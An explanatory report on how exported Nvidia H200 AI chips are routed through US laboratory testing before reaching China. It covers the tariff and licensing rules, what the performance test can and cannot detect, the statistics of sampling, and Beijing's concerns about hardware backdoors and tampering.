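# Verifying exported AI chips: tampering, substitution and who can inspect the hardware

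## How does an AI chip made in Taiwan reach a buyer in China?

Verifying an exported AI chip means establishing that the buyer receives the same hardware that the maker built, the exporter declared and the government licensed, unaltered. The sale of Nvidia's H200 to China has made this a practical problem. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market for AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI models. The H200 was its second most powerful chip when the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow its sale to China. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chip in Taiwan, but American rules require every shipment for China to cross the Pacific for testing in an American laboratory before going back across to China.

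Reuters reported in May 2026 that the detour had made Beijing uneasy about tampering and hidden vulnerabilities (published by Aaj TV as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Its sources described the route mainly as a way around a legal obstacle. Both accounts can be true, because even a stop made for revenue temporarily puts the chips in someone else's custody.

### The parts of an H200

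People use "chip" loosely for the hardware that crosses the border. The circuits are on the die, a single piece of silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and supply it with data. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of HBM and a transfer rate of 4.8 terabytes per second. The package holds the die and memory together on a common base and is the smallest unit that anyone handles outside a factory.

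A package cannot run on its own, so Nvidia offers it either as an SXM module, which fastens flat onto a server board and draws up to 700 watts, or as a card for the standard PCIe slot, which draws up to 600. Most large buyers want the modules in groups. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* describes one such product, a board with eight SXM modules joined by fast NVLink connections. The server around the board adds ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and a management controller, which is a small computer that operators use to start and monitor the machine.

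The accelerator, the management controller and the network cards also each have their own firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. Firmware matters for verification because, unlike with everything else on this list, someone can change it after the hardware has left the factory and leave no physical mark.

American export rules rank accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H200's SXM module. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the hardware skips zeros, but the legal definition excludes it. The rate without sparsity is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, well below the ceiling of 21,000 for sales to China. AMD's MI325X,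 a rival accelerator that the same rules cover, is just under the ceiling.

### Who holds the chip, and where

Nvidia designs the chip in California. TSMC prints many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into dies and mounts each die beside memory that other companies make. A unit bound for China then changes hands roughly as follows.

| Stage | Place | Who holds the unit |
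|---|---|---|
| Wafer, die and package | Taiwan | TSMC |
| Module or board | Varies with the product | A contract manufacturer or server maker |
| Import and payment of duty | United States | The importer and its freight companies, under customs supervision |
| Pre-export test | United States | A private American laboratory |
| Export and arrival | In transit, then mainland China or Hong Kong | Freight companies, then customs |
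| Resale or server assembly | Varies with the seller | A distributor or server maker, unless the buyer deals with Nvidia directly |
| Use | The buyer's data centre | The buyer, or a company that runs the site for it |

Several rows in this table are less definite than they look. Besides the companies that run its chips, Nvidia sells directly to equipment manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). For the Chinese sales, Reuters' sources named Lenovo and Foxconn among a handful of approved distributors, and Lenovo confirmed its own role. Vivian Dong, a lawyer who has argued at length against the arrangement, lists Inspur, H3C and Lenovo among the Chinese firms that build servers around Nvidia's accelerators. There may therefore be zero, one or two additional companies between the American laboratory and the data centre.

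It is also unclear at what stage of assembly the goods must pass through the United States. The export rule uses the term "commodities", and the tariff applies both to a qualifying chip and to an article that contains one. Finished servers would arrive with the management controller and network cards as well as the accelerator. If only modules are sent, a server maker adds those parts later, and nobody in the American laboratory sees them. A buyer worried about the whole machine would want to know which was sent.

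A laboratory may also test only a sample of each batch, in which case most of the chips in a shipment presumably sit in a warehouse while they are in the United States.

### Why the chips stop in the United States

President Trump announced the policy on 8 December 2025. The United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200 and would take 25% of the money. It had already agreed a 15% share with Nvidia and AMD in August, on weaker chips. A White House official explained the mechanics to Reuters, whose report appeared as ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025): the government would collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips came in from Taiwan, and American officials would carry out a security review before the chips went on to China. (The eventual rule gave the review to private laboratories.)

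The United States taxes the chips as imports, even though they are bound for export, because American law forbids charging for the export directly. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department licenses exports, also bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Routing the chips through American customs offered a possible way around the constitutional objection, as Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chips to Undergo US Security Review Before Export to China* pointed out the same week.

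Two documents put the plan into effect in mid-January 2026, and they work only as a pair.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, used to review applications to sell these chips to China with a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces that presumption with case-by-case review, but only for chips exported from the United States after a laboratory there has checked the shipment. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China would still face the presumption of denial.

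The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, covers the import side. It puts a 25% duty on chips within two narrow performance bands, one of which fits the H200 module and the other the MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary judges helpful to the American supply chain. It also rules out drawback, the refund that customs can give when imported goods are re-exported. After the exemptions, the duty applies mainly to chips that enter the United States to be re-exported.

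The duty is drafted so narrowly that it may not cover every version of the H200. The band for the H200 starts above a TPP of 14,000, but the PCIe version has a TPP of about 13,400, calculated as above from Nvidia's published figures.

Revenue explains the chips' route through an American laboratory far better than testing does. Trump came close to saying that the test was a pretext for the tariff when he told reporters at the signing, "We're going to be making 25% of the sale of those chips, basically" (Transport Topics, *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, also argues that BIS sends the chips through an American laboratory so that the United States can charge the tariff. BIS can also supervise an American laboratory more easily than a Taiwanese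 one, but measuring a chip's speed doesn't require the laboratory to be in the United States.

Whether the arrangement is lawful is still disputed. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out both sides. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Critics can argue that nobody would import these chips if the government did not require it, so the policy adjusts imports in order to tax them. Defenders can answer that the duty is charged when the chips enter the country, not when they leave, that it might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in America.

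That last defence looks weak, because no American factory can make either chip (Fritz 2026, *How the Trump Administration Found a Constitutional Workaround*). In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) calls the charge an illegal fee, an unauthorised tax and possibly a breach of the Export Clause.

A court may never hear the argument. The Congressional Research Service observes that Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because they might lose the licences if a court struck down the payment. Dong thinks that competitors, cloud companies and American customers could bring a case instead. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not for an end to the scheme.

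The fiscal explanation makes it less likely that anyone designed the detour to interfere with the chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who could interfere with them.

### From announcement to first deliveries

Permission to sell led to few sales. Much of the record from January to August comes from The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which draws on the Financial Times and others.

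- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 13 to 15 January 2026: BIS announces its rule on the 13th, Trump signs the tariff proclamation on the 14th, and both take effect on the 15th.
- January 2026: Chinese customs block the H200. A fortnight later Beijing conditionally clears three internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, to buy more than 400,000 units between them.
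- 14 May 2026: Reuters reports that Washington has cleared about ten Chinese firms and that Nvidia has not delivered a single chip.
- 31 May 2026: The Commerce Department clarifies that its licence requirement follows companies with headquarters in China or Macau wherever in the world they operate.
- 14 July 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, tells the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s have reached China or Hong Kong.
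- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to the Financial Times.
- 19 November 2026: The House committee publishes licensing records for the six months from December 2025 to May 2026.

The delay came mostly from the Chinese side. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that China's central government had not let its companies buy the chips, because it wanted their investment to go to domestic chipmakers. One of Reuters' sources also said that the firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Suspicion of the hardware may have played a part, but protecting Chinese industry would by itself explain much of the delay.

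The November records are the best public evidence of scale. Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved "more than 879,000", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868. The total includes AMD's products as well as H200s. It also counts approvals rather than deliveries, since the entries carry the note "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports. The 20,000 or so chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August are a little over 2% of the approved total.

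Later deliveries may have raised that share, though Nvidia does not seem to expect many more. In its forecast for the quarter after October, the company assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to a summary of its November filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As of early December 2026, many exports had been permitted, but only a small, uncertain number of machines had been delivered.

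Reports differ on how many chips each buyer may receive. Reuters' sources put the limit at 75,000 in May, and Bloomberg had given the same figure in March, but the Financial Times wrote of 100,000 in August. The Next Web found no documented revision that would explain the difference. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the November records show 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The records also show 150,000 for Tencent, which is over either limit and exactly twice 75,000. Inquisitr gives that number as covering Tencent "and its subsidiaries", so the cap may apply to each licence or each legal entity. This is a guess, and AMD chips in the count could also explain the total.

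It is also unclear where the August chips went. The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies received them, but the chips may not be in mainland China. According to The Next Web, Beijing has told companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, and regulators have let them send it to Hong Kong, which lies beyond the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland can then use the machines over a network link. No public source establishes how many of the 20,000 chips went to Hong Kong. Their location determines which customs service handles their arrival and where an inspector would have to go.

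### Tampering, substitution and three different worries

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a genuine product's circuits, board or firmware. Substitution is the delivery of a different item from the one ordered, licensed or tested. A counterfeit is an item that a seller passes off as something it is not, such as a copy, a weaker chip with new markings, or a used part sold as new. Provenance is an item's documented origin and the record of who has held it since.

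These partly overlap. Delivering a counterfeit is one form of substitution, but someone could also swap a crate of genuine H200s that the laboratory had sampled for a crate of genuine H200s that it had not. Provenance differs from the rest because it is evidence about a chip's past, not a property of the silicon. A chip can have a perfect record and still be bad if one of the holders on the record was dishonest.

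None of the four words would cover a hidden function that Nvidia itself had built into every H200. No one would have tampered with the chip, and the buyer would receive exactly the model it ordered. Comparing it with another genuine H200 would show no difference, because both would contain the function. To assess that possibility, the buyer would have to trust the designer or understand the design.

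The US government worries that a chip may be more powerful than its exporter declared, and that a genuine chip may be diverted to a user or place the licence does not allow. The pre-export test addresses the first risk, since the laboratory must confirm that the performance figures do not exceed those in the licence application. It can do little about diversion. Tang and Tran stress that chips can change hands after import and that shell companies can hide who ends up with them. American officials also have limited means of checking inside China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its Chinese sales.

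Beijing worries that a chip could contain an undeclared function that tracks it, shuts it down or reads the data passing through it. It matters little to Beijing whether Nvidia designed the function into the chip or someone added it while the chip was in America. A performance certificate does almost nothing to address this worry, because a chip with a hidden function could still run at its advertised speed.

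A buyer such as ByteDance or Tencent also risks paying for new H200s and receiving used ones, a commercial problem that doesn't depend on relations between the two governments. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring their H200s. Used units are therefore coming onto the market, and a distributor with a thin margin might be tempted to sell them as new. Neither government would have cause to complain about a refurbished H200 that still ran at full speed, contained nothing hidden and went to the licensed customer, but the buyer would have paid full price for a worn part.

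## What does the American test before export check?

The pre-export test checks whether the chips in a shipment are more powerful than the exporter told the American government. A private laboratory runs the test and may check only a sample. The law does not require anyone to look for altered circuits, extra components or changed firmware. American officials have nonetheless called the test a security review, which suggests a much more thorough inspection.

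### The laboratory and its certificate

The test is one of nine conditions an exporter must meet to get case-by-case review under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule. Most of the others concern the buyer or the American market, such as whether the Chinese military could use the chips and whether American customers would wait longer for theirs.

The rule requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, may control it. The laboratory may not hold a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale, or profit from the export beyond its testing fee.

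The rule is much looser on competence. A laboratory needs enough expertise to confirm the exporter's technical claims, but BIS does not require experience with hardware security or accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual international standard for testing laboratories. BIS also issued the rule without inviting public comment, which the law allows for export controls, so laboratories and chipmakers had no formal opportunity to ask what method to use or how many chips to test.

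The certificate reaches the government in these steps:

1. The exporter applies for a licence and states the chip's performance figures. It either attaches the laboratory's certificate or promises to supply one before export.
2. BIS and other agencies review the application.
3. The laboratory reviews each shipment in the United States and gives the exporter a certificate.
4. The exporter submits the certificate to BIS through SNAP-R, the bureau's online licensing system, and may then ship the chips.

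Applicants only have to promise that the chips will be tested, so BIS can approve a licence before any testing has happened. The number of chips it had approved by May, 879,868, therefore doesn't show how many a laboratory has tested. The test certificate also reaches BIS through the exporter. The buyer has no right to a copy, and China has no part in the test.

The exporter appears to choose the laboratory, and presumably pays it. Company auditors work under a similar arrangement, and the familiar worry is that whoever pays for a check wants it to go smoothly. BIS can, however, disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Any exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS which new one it has chosen. But the rule doesn't provide for retesting chips that the disqualified laboratory has already passed.

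Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher call the reliance on outside laboratories relatively novel in American export licensing (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*). They infer that BIS was no longer satisfied with exporters vouching for their own products. That seems right, although the exporter still picks the laboratory and forwards the result.

### Four figures and two limits

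An exporter has to state five figures for its chip:

- total processing performance (TPP);
- total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory;
- interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and anything outside its package, such as other accelerators;
- copackaged DRAM capacity, the amount of memory inside the package;
- peak power consumption when the chip runs at its maximum TPP.

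The laboratory must confirm all of these except the power consumption. Only two have a limit. TPP must be below 21,000, and total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the model was new, presumably so that nobody can sell a faster version under an old name.

TPP has a precise legal definition, which BIS introduced in October 2023, as Mortlock and colleagues note:

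TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets. The advertised rate therefore already includes the doubling and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

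That multiplication gives 15,832 for the H200's SXM module at 8 bits. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the module does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion operations at 8 bits for the MI325X, which gives 20,919.

| | H200 (SXM) | MI325X | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 2,614.9 trillion | none |
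| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | below 21,000 |
| TPP as a share of the limit | 75% | 99.6% | |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 4,800 | 6,000 | below 6,500 |
| Bandwidth as a share of the limit | 74% | 92% | |

Both chips qualify, the H200 comfortably and the MI325X by only 0.4%. AMD's figure for the MI325X is based on a clock speed of 2,100 megahertz. TPP rises in proportion to clock speed, so about 8 megahertz more would take the chip to the limit. No laboratory could confirm such a small margin by timing the chip as it runs programs, because real programs usually fall well short of the theoretical peak.

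The same difficulty affects the whole test. Running a demanding program on a chip shows that it can go at least that fast, but BIS wants to know that it can't go faster. A slow result is poor evidence of that because firmware can slow the chip during the test and remove the limit later. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to establish how many of the chip's processing units are active, how fast they can run and whether the restriction is permanent. BIS does not specify how to do this, and a laboratory might well identify the model, run a few standard programs and compare the results with the data sheet.

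For a well-known product, the test is probably enough to protect the American interest. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, have roughly twice its total processing performance (TPP). Almost any benchmark would reveal a Blackwell chip labeled as an H200, unless someone had deliberately slowed it down.

The buyer gets less protection, because the laboratory has to confirm that the four figures are "at or below" those in the application, not that they match. Suppose someone substituted H100s for H200s. The H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same TPP and the same links to other chips, but its standard version has slower memory and only 80 gigabytes of it instead of 141. It would satisfy "at or below" on every figure. A conscientious laboratory would still refuse to certify it, because the rule also requires the exporter's description to be accurate. A laboratory that checked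 only for excess performance could let it through, and the buyer would get less memory than they paid for. Either laboratory would pass a used H200 in good working order.

### From "security review" to performance test

The White House described the check before BIS had written it. On 8 December 2025 an official promised what Profit by Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) called a "security review by U.S. officials". Three days later the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the chips would go to China only after "a security inspection here in the United States", according to Yang (2025), in *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*. The Wall Street Journal's government sources also spoke of a special security review, according to Asia Business Daily, which already reported doubts about how effective it would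 be.

By January the description no longer mentioned the officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release, refers to independent third-party testing to verify the product's "performance and security". But the rule it announced contains no security test. According to BIS's summary at the head of the rule, the testing is meant to verify the product's "performance specifications", and the operative text calls for the laboratory to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" that the exporter described.

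Elsewhere in the rule, "security" means the security of the buyer's premises and the buyer's procedures for keeping unauthorised users off the machines. The press release may have conflated two conditions. Alternatively, "security review" may have been a loose name for an export-control check, which serves national security by keeping stronger chips out of China.

A laboratory may look for undeclared functions, such as a way to switch the chip off remotely, but the rule does not require it to. The best case for a broader reading rests on the word "functions", since an undeclared function would arguably make the exporter's description inaccurate, and the laboratory ought not to certify it. But the laboratory only has to compare the chip with what the exporter wrote down, which would not include an undeclared function. Every example BIS gives of something to confirm is a performance figure.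 The law firm Covington (2026) also takes the test to cover functional and technical specifications.

Under the January rule, a private company tests the chips, and its job is narrower than a buyer might have expected. Someone who had heard only the December statements could reasonably have thought that American officials would open up the hardware. A Chinese regulator may not find the January rule much more reassuring, since the chips still spend time in an American facility and nobody there has to certify that they are free of tampering.

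### Does the government do any checking of its own?

BIS could test a few chips itself. In the rule, it commits to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what exporters certify, using any methods it thinks appropriate. Customs officers can also open cargo that enters or leaves the country. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* describes the detour through the United States as a trail that allows customs and Commerce Department inspectors to verify compliance.

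However, verifying compliance could mean only comparing model numbers and quantities with the licence, which an inspector can do without switching on a chip. No public document describes a separate government inspection of the hardware for tampering or performance. The review by officials promised in December seems to have become the laboratory test, which BIS reserves the right to check.

Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have publicly named a testing laboratory, and no laboratory appears to have published its method or results. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, spoke in July of "minimal exports" to China, so at least one laboratory has presumably done the testing. Nvidia has since described its limited shipments as legal and authorised, which under the rule would mean that a laboratory certified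 them.

Exporters have to give BIS the testing laboratory's name and American address. Outsiders cannot tell whether a certificate is based on extensive measurements or only a reading of the data sheet. There may be little to certify for now, because Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals it already held, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

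Because the bureau has so much discretion, its leadership's willingness to slow a shipment down matters. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, reported that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other government departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc had not independently verified the account.

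The objections may have been about the rule's conditions on American supply, which were contentious from the start, rather than about testing. According to Mortlock and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in January that BIS could not in good faith approve a single H200 licence while demand in the United States far exceeded supply.

Stanciuc's article includes no official reply. The closest to one came on 20 November, when BIS and Nvidia responded to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licensing records. According to PBS News, a BIS spokesperson said that the January rule had imposed significant extra national-security requirements on applicants, and pointed to the bureau's record of openness with Congress. Nvidia said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Neither statement, as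 PBS News reported it, addresses the claim about Kessler. The length of the process Nvidia described doesn't rule the claim out, because the final stage could still have been rushed.

Pressure on licensing staff could affect their bureau's decisions about whether a laboratory is qualified, whether its certificate is good enough and whether to verify it independently. It would not change what the laboratory measures. If The Information's sources are right, an employee who wanted to hold back a shipment because of a weak certificate would have been at odds with the bureau's head.

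### What a sample can catch

The rule's operative text requires the laboratory to review every shipment. BIS explains in the preamble that the laboratory need not review every chip, and that a "representative sampling of a batch" is enough. BIS does not specify a sample size, define a batch or set a target for how likely the laboratory should be to find a problem.

The chance of finding one is easy to calculate. Suppose that a shipment contains N chips, that k of them are altered and that the laboratory tests n chips chosen at random. Suppose also, for the moment, that the test always recognises an altered chip. The chance of catching at least one is

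1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the samples that miss every altered chip, and the bottom counts all possible samples. The fraction is therefore the chance that the laboratory finds nothing, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that it finds something.

Take a shipment of 10,000, about the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had each received by August.

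| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 catches at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 10% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 64% | 294 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 59 |

Testing a small sample usually reveals common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If an exporter slipped 500 overpowered chips into the shipment, a laboratory that tested 100 chips would almost certainly notice. An exporter would have to misdescribe its goods in bulk to make money from it, so sampling suits the American concern quite well.

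Testing a sample does little to address a buyer's fear of sabotage, because someone who wanted to spy on a data centre might need only a few altered machines. If ten chips in the shipment were altered, a sample of 100 would miss all of them nine times out of ten. The laboratory would have to test more than a quarter of the shipment to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

These figures also assume that every chip is equally likely to be sampled. If chips arrive on boards of eight, the laboratory would probably test them a board at a time. Ten altered chips could then all be on two of the 1,250 boards, and a laboratory that tested 13 boards, or 104 chips, would have only about a 2% chance of picking at least one of those two. An insider who knew which crates the laboratory would open could reduce that chance to zero. The preamble appears to let the laboratory choose which chips to test,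 which helps against an exporter who wants to steer it towards good crates but not against a dishonest person at the laboratory.

The largest assumption is that the test recognises an altered chip when it meets one. Suppose instead that it does so with probability d. If the laboratory tests every chip in the shipment, and each altered chip has the same independent chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of k is

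1 − (1 − d)^k

When d is zero, this is zero, however large k is. An implant that copies data, or a hidden circuit that waits for a signal, can leave the chip's speed, memory and links to other chips unchanged, so a test of those four figures would have a d of zero for that alteration. Even if the laboratory tested all 10,000 chips, it would detect no alterations, and the buyer would receive satisfactory results for every chip. The laboratory would also pass a shipment if the designer had built a hidden function into every H200, even though any sample would contain it. Only a different kind of examination could raise d, and the rule does not require one.

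Even a perfect test would show only the condition of the chips on the day they were tested. The rule does not require the laboratory to list serial numbers, seal the crates after testing or examine the chips again on arrival. A freight worker could swap a crate the next morning and the certificate would still be formally valid. Someone could also install new firmware weeks later without opening a box. Tang and Tran, writing from the American side, note that the licence conditions are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

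## What does Beijing fear, and on what evidence?

In 2025, Chinese regulators publicly raised the fear that Nvidia may have designed a way to track or shut down its H20 chips. The H20 is weaker than the H200, and Washington did not require it to pass through an American laboratory. The other fear, that someone could alter an H200 during its stop in the United States, has reached the public only through anonymous sources. No one appears to have publicly shown an altered accelerator that confirms either fear. The evidence is indirect. American agencies have interfered with other equipment in transit, and American politicians want exported chips to report their location.

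### The H20 summons

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked the chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia.

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC alleged that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. In support, it said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit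 supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal access controls.

Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself. The CAC did not name the experts, identify a vulnerability or describe an incident. If the technology is mature, Nvidia could build it into a chip, but that doesn't mean it has.

Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors added during design or manufacturing. It said manufacturers could use them to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data, and suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The advice was general, and much of it applies more to phones than to AI accelerators, which have no cameras or microphones.

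A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the largest fine Nvidia risked at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC began reviewing the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

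The CAC had not opened a formal review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, and it does not appear to have opened one or published any findings about the H20 since. The lack of published findings does not show that the chip is secure. Even when the CAC failed Micron, it announced serious security problems without giving technical details, so buyers could not check its reasoning.

The next day, state-linked media took up the accusation in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which demanded "convincing security proofs". Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* attributes the commentary to the social media account of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, disputes the widespread report that the newspaper published it, so the commentary is weak evidence of the Party's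 official position.

Later in August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further than the CAC by claiming that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*. Yuyuan Tantian's article also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, GDN Online reports. These lesser complaints suggest that the writer had no proof that Nvidia could switch off Chinese data centres.

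Independent commentators also argued from what was possible. Asia Times quotes the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who wrote that Nvidia's chips contain areas of encrypted data, which would make it technically possible to add a backdoor. Another argument in the same coverage, which draws on Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, is that someone could plant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested, and that Chinese users would struggle to notice. This argument comes closest to the later worry about the American laboratory, although no such laboratory was involved at the time.

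### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It then published a longer argument, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. Some American policymakers wanted chips to have a kill switch, a control that could disable them remotely without the user's consent, and Nvidia argued that no chip should have one.

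Nvidia argues that whoever discovers a hidden control can use it, so a kill switch built for the American government would also be a target for criminals and hostile states. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip was meant to encrypt communications while still letting the government decrypt them. Researchers found flaws that would have let people tamper with the system, and the government's access discouraged users.

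Supporters of a kill switch sometimes compare it to the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone. Nvidia replies that a phone's owner chooses to use that software and controls it. It says a kill switch is like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia's post makes a good argument against building a backdoor, and the company does have a lot to lose if anyone finds one. The post is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a company that had built one would presumably deny it too. Nvidia says secure products need "independent validation", but it doesn't point to an outside examination that a Chinese buyer could consult.

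Nvidia can also speak only for its own work. Even if its denial is true, someone else could alter an H200 after it leaves the factory, and Nvidia might never know.

### Unease about the American stop

Reuters reported Beijing's worry about the detour in a single sentence of a May 2026 article. In the version Daily Sabah published, Reuters wrote that the arrangement "has prompted unease in Beijing over potential tampering or hidden vulnerabilities". Reuters relied on anonymous sources throughout the article but did not attribute this claim to any of them. It also did not say which officials were uneasy, or whether they had evidence or were simply uncomfortable with the route. Two Chinese ministries did not answer its questions.

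No Chinese authority appears to have publicly complained about the detour. The report is still plausible, because a government that had already accused Nvidia of hiding functions in its chips would be unlikely to welcome a rule that sent those chips through an American facility first. But one unattributed sentence is not enough to establish how much the worry affected China's decisions.

A fourth anonymous source told Reuters that pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them tightly. The source linked this to two recent regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, which had set off a search across government for foreign dependencies in critical technology. Reuters did not name the regulations, but they are probably Orders 834 and 835, issued within a week of each other in April 2026.

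Order 834 covers the security of industrial and supply chains. It sets up ways to monitor and assess risks to important supply chains and allows the authorities to investigate and take countermeasures, according to White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. Order 835 covers foreign laws that reach into China. It adds to Beijing's existing powers to retaliate against foreign sanctions and foreign companies that carry them out, as Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains.

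The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) that the two orders contain little that is wholly new and mainly organise and selectively expand tools China has developed since 2020.

Both orders bear on the H200, but neither seems to be chiefly about tampering. The American licence conditions govern who may use the chips and how the buyer must secure them, which Beijing could easily see as foreign law applied inside Chinese data centres. Order 834 addresses dependence rather than hidden functions. If dependence is the real objection, inspecting the chips will not remove it, because Washington can cut off the supply of even untampered chips overnight, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

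### Has the United States interfered with hardware before?

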